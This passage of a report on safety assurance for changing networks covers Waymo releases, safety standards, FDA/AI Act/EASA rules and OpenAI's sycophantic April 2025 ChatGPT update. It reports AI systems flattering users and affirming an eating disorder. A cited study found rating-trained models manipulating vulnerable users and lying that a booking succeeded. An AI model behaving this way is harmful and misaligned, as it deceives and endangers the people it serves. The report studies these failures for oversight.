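Waymo's statement about citations raises the question of what can be inferred from a period without incidents. Suppose incidents occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is ln 20, or about 3. After n miles without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n per mile.

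At four million miles a week, one week without an event gives an upper bound of 3/4,000,000 events per mile, or one event per 1.3 million miles. A fleet with that rate would average three events a week. The same holds for a record of any length, so a month without an event is compatible with a true average of up to three events a month.

The faulty August release shows why short trials are weak evidence. At the weekly rate that NHTSA gives, the fleet drove about 17 million miles between mid-September and 14 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 related citations in that period, or one per 1.4 million miles. A million-mile trial of the release would have had about an even chance of producing no citations. Illegal passes of school buses must have outnumbered citations, so a trial with careful monitoring would have been more likely to reveal the fault.

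If about 20 of the weeks between March and November 2026 fell in term time, the fleet drove some 80 million miles in them without a citation, which puts the upper bound on the citation rate at one per 27 million miles. This would be a large improvement on the autumn of 2025, assuming that cameras and police caught the same share of illegal passes in both periods and that Waymo's cars met school buses about as often per mile.

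Encounters with stopped school buses are a better measure of this hazard than miles, because driving on a freeway at midnight provides no evidence of how the car behaves around buses. If a fleet meets one stopped school bus every 20,000 miles (another invented figure), a week of four million miles includes 200 encounters, and a week without a failure shows only that the car fails at fewer than 1.5% of them. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 15 such weeks. A fleet that stays parked during the school run would never collect them, so an operator under that restriction has to gather the evidence another way, such as with a trained driver behind the wheel.

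### Carrying old miles over to a new release

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million driverless miles by July 2025. If a given kind of event had never occurred in those miles, the bound on its rate would have been one per 33 million miles. But that bound would apply only to the software that drove those miles. The August release introduced a fault that none of the earlier driving could have revealed.

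Counting miles driven with an old release as evidence for a changed network assumes that the new release behaves at least as safely as the old one in every situation that could lead to the event. It also assumes that the cars meet those situations about as often as before, an assumption that weakens when the operator adds a city, a season or a type of road. Finally, it assumes that monitoring is as likely as before to notice an event.

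One way to express doubt about this is to give old miles a weight, w, between 0 and 1. With 100 million clean miles on the old release and 4 million on the new one, the effective total is 4 + 100w million. If w is 1, the bound is one event per 35 million miles. At 0.1 it is one per 4.7 million, and at 0 only the new miles count and the bound returns to one per 1.3 million. The choice of w is a judgement about the change. For the school bus hazard, the right weight for the August release turned out to be close to zero, although an engineer might have chosen a high one because the update was not aimed at school buses.

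Engineers can make this judgement better by replaying recorded encounters with school buses through both releases and examining every case in which the new one would move and the old one would stay. If they find no such case in 2,000 recorded encounters, they can use the 3/n rule to estimate that fewer than 0.15% of similar encounters would involve a harmful difference. This test could well have exposed the August fault if the recordings included enough buses and the engineers checked the car's actions as well as its predictions.

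Replay is limited because recorded traffic doesn't react when the new software behaves differently, and because the recordings contain only situations the fleet has already encountered. Replay also omits the remote staff unless someone simulates them. On 12 January the car's behaviour depended on a reply from remote staff in Michigan, which comparing two software releases would not have tested.

### UL 4600 and ISO 21448 during operation

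Two voluntary standards deal with this kind of evidence. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, applies to vehicles and other products that operate without a human supervisor. Koopman was its main author. To comply, the developer must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument has to cover people and procedures as well as software, so it must include the remote staff.

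UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators during operation. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, and the developer must investigate and correct the system or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer must also reassess the safety case when the system or its environment changes.

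For the power cut, a suitable claim would have been that remote staff answer requests quickly enough to keep stopped cars from obstructing traffic. The indicator could be the share of requests answered within 30 seconds. That share would have fallen below any sensible threshold early in the San Francisco backlog, when suspending the service could still have kept many cars off the streets. For school buses, tracking the share of encounters in which the software plans to move while the stop arm is out would reveal a problem sooner than waiting for illegal passes, because many such plans never lead to a pass.

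ISO 21448, a 2022 standard from the International Organization for Standardization on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. These hazards come from a gap in the specification, a limit in performance or foreseeable misuse. A triggering condition, such as unusual lighting or an unusual junction, turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. Hundreds of traffic signals going dark at once is another such condition. Waymo's cars stopped and waited as designed, so an analysis that looked only for faulty components would have found no fault.

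Under the standard, the developer sets up field monitoring before release and continues it throughout operation. When a report reveals an unknown hazard, or shows that a known one is more likely than the analysis assumed, the developer evaluates the risk and decides what to do, which may include changing the software or restricting its use. Waymo's chronology for the August release broadly follows this process, from a monitored event to a diagnosis and then a hotfix. Later events are harder to reconcile with the standard, because the cars passed more school buses after the hotfix, which called for a new evaluation of the risk and of the decision to keep operating during school hours.

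Both standards go further than the IEEE hazard task described at the start, because they require field measurements as well as a comparison of documents. Neither specifies how many miles or encounters a new release must complete before its developer may rely on it. The developer proposes that number and has to defend it. When a fleet receives new software every few weeks, the next release may arrive before the last one has driven far enough to provide much evidence.

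## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: learning from users' approval

In April 2025, the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was GPT-4o, a network that OpenAI updated periodically. That month, OpenAI trained it partly on whether users had liked its answers, using data from service much as Waymo does.

The April release flattered users and endorsed their ideas so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

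### A new signal in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company prepares an update. Engineers take a network already trained on a large body of data and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

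The April update combined changes to ChatGPT's use of feedback, its memory and how recent its data was. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. The primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Users' approval is 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one, and the new signal adds 0.4 times the approval score to each answer's score. The other changes slightly weaken the primary signal's penalty for flattery, raising the flattering answer's primary score from 0.6 to 0.7.

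| Changes made | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ratings signal only | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Other changes only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 1.04 | 1.06 |

Training favours flattery only in the last row, so engineers who tested the two changes separately would have approved both.

### What the tests showed

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which small groups of users tried different versions. A version known internally as HH did best, because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

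The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH, in what the company calls a "vibe check". They thought it felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

| Evidence | Result for the April update | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations: fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Supported it |
| Safety evaluations: malicious use, and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide | Passed | Could have blocked it |
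| Evaluations of hallucination and deception | Not published | Mostly tracked progress |
| Expert spot checks | Behaviour "felt" slightly off | Did not block it |
| A/B tests | Users liked it | Decided in its favour |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the release process | None |

The two accounts differ on what the experts noticed. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, the release process's most useful finding did not reach the decision meeting.

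OpenAI had to decide whether to release the update when its measurements were good but a few experts had doubts. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### Five days in April

OpenAI gives these dates for 2025:

- On Thursday 24 April it began sending the update to users, and on Friday 25 April it finished.
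- Over the next two days it watched early usage and user feedback. By Sunday 27 April the staff could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended.
- Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This changed the network's input and left its weights alone, so it took effect quickly.
- On Monday 28 April they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

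ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account. Some of the flattery was merely silly, as when ChatGPT told a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a worse case, a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user posed as someone with an eating disorder, asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them. OpenAI conceded that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

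OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries included GG. OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the sycophancy that HH had added but left GG's milder form.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot measure the harm done by the April update, because they span a much longer period than the days HH was in service and a crisis during a conversation can have other causes.

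### How approval becomes flattery

Users at least sometimes reward agreement, and training on their ratings makes the model more likely to agree. Offline tests miss this change if they measure only whether the model can solve problems or refuse malicious requests. An A/B test that counts approval and return visits is also a poor check, because it measures much the same thing that training has just increased. Users then rate conversations with the more agreeable model, which is an example of the feedback described earlier.

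Some months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had demonstrated the mechanism with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a small language model with ordinary safety training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, simulated users talked about a temptation such as drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging it. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before the retraining.

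The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In another setting, the model lied to users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the original model began talking users out of booking. The simulated users were easier to exploit than most real people, so the experiment shows that training on ratings can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does.

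Ratings from real users support part of this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false. Ratings therefore reflect harm mainly when users notice it. Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical answer.

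*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. By the end of training on example answers, before any training on preferences, the models had reached at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The tendency was thus largely present before anyone's approval entered the training. But these models learned preferences from prepared comparisons of answers, whereas OpenAI added live ratings to a model already in service, so the finding doesn't rule out that live ratings amplify the tendency.

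Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, question whether users always want more agreement. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants rated a chatbot with extra sycophancy as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's first inclination than against it, yet talking to it brought people with opposite inclinations closer together. This is good evidence that a sycophantic chatbot can still inform people. It is weaker evidence about people in distress, because the tasks were economic and the results are averages.

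### An average that hides the harm

Consider 100,000 rated conversations a day, of which 2,000 are with users in a fragile state. All the figures are invented.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 98,000 other conversations | 70% | 74% |
| Approval among the 2,000 with vulnerable users | 50% | 80% |
| Overall approval | 69.6% | 74.1% |
| Harmful answers to vulnerable users | 100 | 500 |

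Overall approval rises by 4.5 points while harmful answers increase fivefold. Separating the ratings by group would make the results look even better, because the vulnerable users' approval rose most. Even if all of them had disliked the new answers, overall approval would still have risen, to 72.5%.

A reviewer who read 2,000 random conversations, a fiftieth of the total, would expect to find 2 harmful answers before the update and 10 after it. A reviewer who knew what to look for could therefore detect an increase that the ratings from all the conversations do not show.

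### Who could stop a release

OpenAI's release process is an operating procedure too. In April 2025, it allowed safety evaluations to block a release, but not experts' doubts, and it had no rule for what to do when those doubts conflicted with the measurements. OpenAI settled the conflict case by case when deciding whether to launch, weighing the product's popularity against the experts' feeling.

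The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. A reviewer could have found this gap by comparing the two on paper. Testing for sycophancy was already possible, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- Staff would formally approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and could block it over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even on qualitative evidence and with good A/B results.
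- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the release process.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI had also said in its first account that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The first promise addresses the central failure, but it sets no threshold, so it still depends on someone being willing to stop a release that users like. Volunteers for an alpha phase may also include few of the people most at risk.

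Commercial pressure continued. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Complaints about an alarm tempt an operator to relax it in the same way, and a written limit makes the temptation easier to resist.

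### Sycophancy in later models

In the most direct comparison, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns at a time, and had people grade the replies. GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, support for delusions and bad advice, weighted by strength. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. The test used only 14 scenarios, and the graders agreed with one another only moderately.

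They also ran the same conversations through the programming interface that most researchers use, where GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly as in the ordinary chat window. Two months earlier, another group had tested GPT-5 through this interface and found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. The new test found the opposite. The two groups' results for GPT-4o roughly agreed, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal. A hazard analysis that cites a test of "GPT-5" therefore needs to give the date and the interface.

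Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. This eases the worry that competition makes models more sycophantic, but there is also little sign that sycophancy is steadily declining across the industry.

*FIGS* (September 2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. A prompt telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but cold or paternalistic failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5% of the relevant conversations for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. About half of the new failures were severe. A developer who tracks only sycophancy could miss this increase.

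### Forecasting behaviour before release

By 2026 OpenAI had a better way to estimate what a new model would do in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the two sets of misbehaviour rates.

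One advantage of simulated conversations is that they give the model little cause to behave as if it were being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and about 99% or more of conventional evaluations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially.

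None of the 20 categories is sycophancy. Two come close, and the forecast was too low for both:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 turns | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Managers who relied on the first row would have expected emotional reliance to improve slightly, but its rate rose about two and a half times. The sample had some 700,000 conversations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The method replaces one answer in a conversation the user had with an older model, so it leaves out how the user would have responded to the new one. Replayed traffic has the same limitation in tests of driverless cars. This may matter for reliance, which builds up over many exchanges. However, Williams and colleagues attribute their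 largest errors mainly to technical differences between the simulation and the live service, and early trials with several turns brought no clear improvement.

OpenAI adds that the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. If 500 million weekly users each sent one message, a failure at that rate would still occur 2,500 times a week.

### Where the comparison with flight control breaks down

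GPT-4o changed only when OpenAI released an update, so the company had a finished version to test and an older one to restore. The NF-15B's engineers had neither, because the weights of its neural network changed in flight.

The harm was also much harder to detect. An accelerometer registers a hardover within a fraction of a second, but a user may leave satisfied after a chatbot confirms their false belief. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, *Who's in Charge?* found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076%. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations. The number that end in harm is unknown because users rarely return to report it.

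Courts may have to decide who is responsible for such harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by late November 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before taking his life in April, filed a wrongful-death suit that August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and said it was working to make the chatbot more supportive in a crisis. Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, so the case does not concern the April update alone.

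The NF-15B's pilots could say how hard a lurch they would accept, but there is no agreed limit for flattery. An upper limit alone would not be enough, since the *FIGS* results suggest that reducing sycophancy can increase coldness. The right balance for someone testing a business idea may also be wrong for someone in a crisis.

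## Rules for networks that change after approval

Makers of medical devices and aircraft need a regulator's approval, whereas OpenAI needed none to release its April 2025 update to ChatGPT. The approval covers the product the regulator examined. If the neural network inside that product later changes, somebody has to decide whether the approval still holds.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree on changes with it in advance. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar exception and also requires monitoring of the system in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter, and its guidance covers networks that finish learning before they are used in flight.

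### What goes into a change control plan

A device maker normally has to send FDA a new application, called a marketing submission, before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker who retrains a network four times a year could therefore face four reviews a year. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device needs no further application if it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

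FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the agency's reasons. Networks can improve by learning from data gathered in use, and reviewing a plan once is often less of a burden than reviewing every change. The guidance is not binding. It divides a plan into three parts, which FDA's August 2025 edition keeps:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should reach. It also states how often updates will come, whether every device gets the same one, and whether software installs them without human review.
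- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the network, test it and release it. The maker fixes the pass marks beforehand.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change by itself, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

OpenAI's April update illustrates the need for the last part, since each of its changes had looked beneficial separately.

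The protocol should compare every new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. If each update were compared only with the version before it and could detect up to one percentage point less disease, ten updates could lose ten points and all pass. Applying the same limit to a comparison with the original keeps the total loss to one point. But if that were the only comparison, a network that had gained six points over the years could lose them all in one update and still pass.

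The guidance covers continuous learning. FDA is willing to consider plans in which software changes the network automatically, but warns that these plans are more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates.

### A skin camera, inside and outside its plan

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions to help primary care staff with diagnosis. The maker has validated it with one specific camera. The plan would extend its use to phones and tablets whose cameras meet a written minimum specification, as long as the software reaches a predefined level of performance in a predefined test.

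The maker first tries two phones. Both cameras meet the specification, and the results are statistically equivalent to those with the original camera. The maker updates the label, tells users which phones now work and records the change in its own quality system. FDA doesn't require a new submission.

Next, the maker wants to use a thermographic camera, which records heat. The plan doesn't cover this technology, so the maker has to make a new submission. The maker also needs a new submission to offer the software directly to patients and have it advise them to see a dermatologist. The important change there is who uses the software, which brings risks that the plan doesn't cover.

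Even an improvement can fall outside a plan. In another example, a maker retrains software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The retrained network turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs to file a new submission.

After any change, the maker has to work out which of these situations it is in:

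1. The plan lists the change and the maker followed the protocol. The maker can release it and keep a record.
2. The plan doesn't list the change. The ordinary rules then decide whether the maker needs a new submission.
3. The plan lists the change but the maker departed from the protocol, for example by using a different method to establish the correct diagnoses in the test data. The maker will probably need a new submission.

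If a maker releases a change that breaches the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the statute, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. If the retrained network fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records it and does not release the change.

Rejecting a change keeps the older network in use, and problems with that network may be why it was retrained. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents software that separately assesses whether a new version is fit for release and whether the version in service warrants an alarm. It was tested on a network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. With badly corrupted data, the share of sepsis cases that the retrained network caught fell to 42.8%, and the software rejected it. The released version failed on the same data, so the software also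 raised an alarm. A maker in that position has no acceptable version to offer, so the hospital needs a fallback.

### Few plans and thin public summaries

Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan, but published counts of those that do differ. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 among 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found plans for another 22 radiology devices cleared in 2025. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 add up to 50, which is more than Dabek's total for all three years.

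The records may be part of the problem. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans, FDA's public database did not match the device's summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancies manually.

Dabek's group called the low use a missed opportunity and thought makers face barriers nobody has yet identified. Some makers may also not want to change their networks, and so would have no use for a plan.

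The maker of Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, is one that has used its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated network had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The network stays fixed between updates, which Afdideh and colleagues describe as the general practice, so a plan usually produces a network that is updated periodically rather than one that learns continuously.

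The public can see only part of these plans. Eglovitch reports that 72% of the 43 plans disclosed all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. The radiology review found that none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or a drift threshold that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, because makers can withhold trade secrets from the public. But a hospital can't learn from the summary which measurement would show that its network had become worse.

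### Measuring performance in use

FDA expects makers to monitor their devices after each change, but it has not yet settled how to measure an AI device's performance in ordinary use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA asked hospitals and makers what they measure, how they detect drift and what triggers a closer look. It acknowledged that stored test data and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing surroundings, and said the request proposed no change of policy.

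Comments closed on 1 December 2025. In August 2026, FDA again asked for views on monitoring after sale, in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the agency's 2026 priorities, but as future work. In November, the nonprofit ECRI said it would work with FDA to track AI devices in hospitals and was looking for hospitals to help develop a method (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026)).

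The existing reporting system was built for accidents. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices, which found that nobody can report drift because drift is not an adverse event. A decline can easily escape notice. In an invented example, a hospital sees 200 patients a year with a certain disease, and its network misses the disease in 10% of them, or about 20. If the network deteriorates and misses 13%, the count rises to about 26. Chance alone moves the yearly count by about four in either direction, so the hospital has little reason to suspect a decline. If fifty such hospitals pooled their results, they would see misses rise from about 1,000 to 1,300, which chance could not explain.

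Changes in the inputs are easier to detect than changes in accuracy, because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. Afdideh and colleagues tested whether their software could distinguish one hospital's patients from another's. With batches of 500 patients or more, it detected every change of hospital at its lower threshold, and it raised no false alarms when the hospital stayed the same. It does not detect changes in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, such as the drift that the pool's new roof caused.

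### What the AI Act requires of systems that keep learning

The AI Act is binding law. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and AI used in areas such as recruitment. Before selling such a system, the provider, usually the maker, must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation that Annex IV requires.

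This is the clause that IEEE's operation tasks lack, because it gives a change that nobody individually proposes a place in the rules. The Act surrounds it with other duties:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life, using data from monitoring after sale |
| 13 | Provider | Describe the predetermined changes and the necessary maintenance in the instructions for use |
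| 15(4) | Provider | Eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs |
| 26 | Deployer, the organisation using the system | Follow the instructions and monitor the system; suspend use and inform the provider and authorities if it may present a risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data over the system's lifetime, under a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days after a death |

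These are general limits, but Article 73 sets a two-day limit for some incidents, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, the Act requires these reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries.

Article 15(4) covers the kind of feedback that kept low-dose days out of the pool's records and rewarded ChatGPT for flattery. The Act lets the provider choose how to address it. A hospital network could, for instance, learn only from cases in which the doctor recorded a diagnosis before seeing the network's answer. This would take the doctors some time, and the provider would have to check that they record their diagnoses first.

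The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

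These duties apply to systems already on the market at the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. The rule spares makers from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason not to change an old network.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define its predetermined changes. A medical device must also satisfy the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on changes and, according to Afdideh and colleagues, no equivalent of the American change control plan. A change could thus be acceptable under one law but require a new assessment under the other. A proposed reform would add such plans to that regulation.

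### EASA and learning in flight

EASA's main guidance is a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers machine learning at Level 1, where the system assists a person, and Level 2, where a person and the system work together. It addresses offline learning, which ends before approval, and gives no way to approve a network that changes its own weights in flight.

In November 2025 the agency then published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers the same two levels and includes supervised and unsupervised learning. These terms describe whether the training data include correct answers, and neither implies that a network may keep learning in service. EASA planned a second proposal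 for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of work running to 2027, with a third issue of the concept paper also forthcoming.

An applicant can therefore train a network, freeze it, verify it and seek approval. They can also gather flight data, retrain the network on the ground and submit the result as a design change. In-flight learning is out of scope but not banned, though anyone who wanted to use it would presumably have to agree special conditions with EASA first.

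The AI Act does not require EASA to be more permissive. The Act applies to aviation mostly through EASA's own rules, and EASA states that its proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2. That section contains the duty to control feedback, but the exception for predetermined changes is in another section, so EASA can adopt the duty without the exception.

### The argument for freezing a network before it flies

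The case for freezing a network rests on the order in which engineers produce evidence. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe that order in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a non-binding report by EASA and the company Daedalean. Engineers set requirements and prepare separate data for training and testing. They train a network, evaluate the finished version on the test data, adapt it to the aircraft's computer and verify it again there, because moving a network to different hardware can alter its performance. A fundamental requirement is that the guarantees from development still hold in operation.

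A network that learns in flight changes after the last of these checks. Each new set of weights would need its own evaluation, but the test data and independent engineer required for it are not on board the aircraft.

Freezing the weights also keeps a fleet uniform. If 300 aircraft leave the factory with the same network and each one learns from its own flights, the operator soon has 300 different networks. Investigators can then learn little about the other 299 from an incident on one aircraft, and they can reproduce the incident only if they have the weights from that moment. With frozen weights, a single investigation can lead to a correction for the whole fleet.

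A uniform fleet has a drawback too, because every aircraft has the same flaws. Waymo's August release, for example, put the same flaw in cars in multiple cities. Supporters of freezing can reply that engineers at least knew where the flaw was and could fix it everywhere.

The preference for frozen networks comes partly from the available methods. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a widely applicable way to argue that a learned component is safe. It concentrates on offline supervised learning because that is the most common kind in autonomous systems. This gives developers of frozen networks a worked-out method, but the focus on offline learning is not evidence that every form of learning in service is unsafe. The NF-15B, for example, flew with a network that learned in flight, under tight limits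 and with a test pilot ready to disengage it.

### One replaced camera under each set of rules

Suppose a clinic uses a network to examine photographs of skin lesions. Its camera breaks, the supplier no longer sells that model, and a technician installs a newer one that renders colours differently. Months later, the network's maker releases a version retrained on photographs from the new camera.

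The change involves two hazards. The old weights must handle unfamiliar inputs until the retrained network arrives, and the new weights may then have faults of their own. Suppose, using invented figures, that the network missed 8% of melanomas with the old camera and misses 14% with the new one. If the clinics that have switched cameras photograph 40 melanomas a month and the update takes three months, the network misses about seven more patients than it would have with the old camera. Rules about updates don't protect those patients, because nobody has changed the network yet.

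For aviation, the equivalent is a new camera feeding a network that spots other aircraft, the application that Cima and colleagues study. The rules then assign the work as follows:

| Question | FDA plan | AI Act | European aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice the new camera? | The maker, through its monitoring | The clinic, if it controls the input data, and the provider through its monitoring | Maintenance staff, before the aircraft flies |
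| When may the retrained network enter service? | Once it passes the plan's tests, if the plan covers such cameras | At once, if the provider fixed this change at the first assessment | After approval of the design change |
| Who updates the hazard analysis? | The maker | The provider | The company that holds the design approval |
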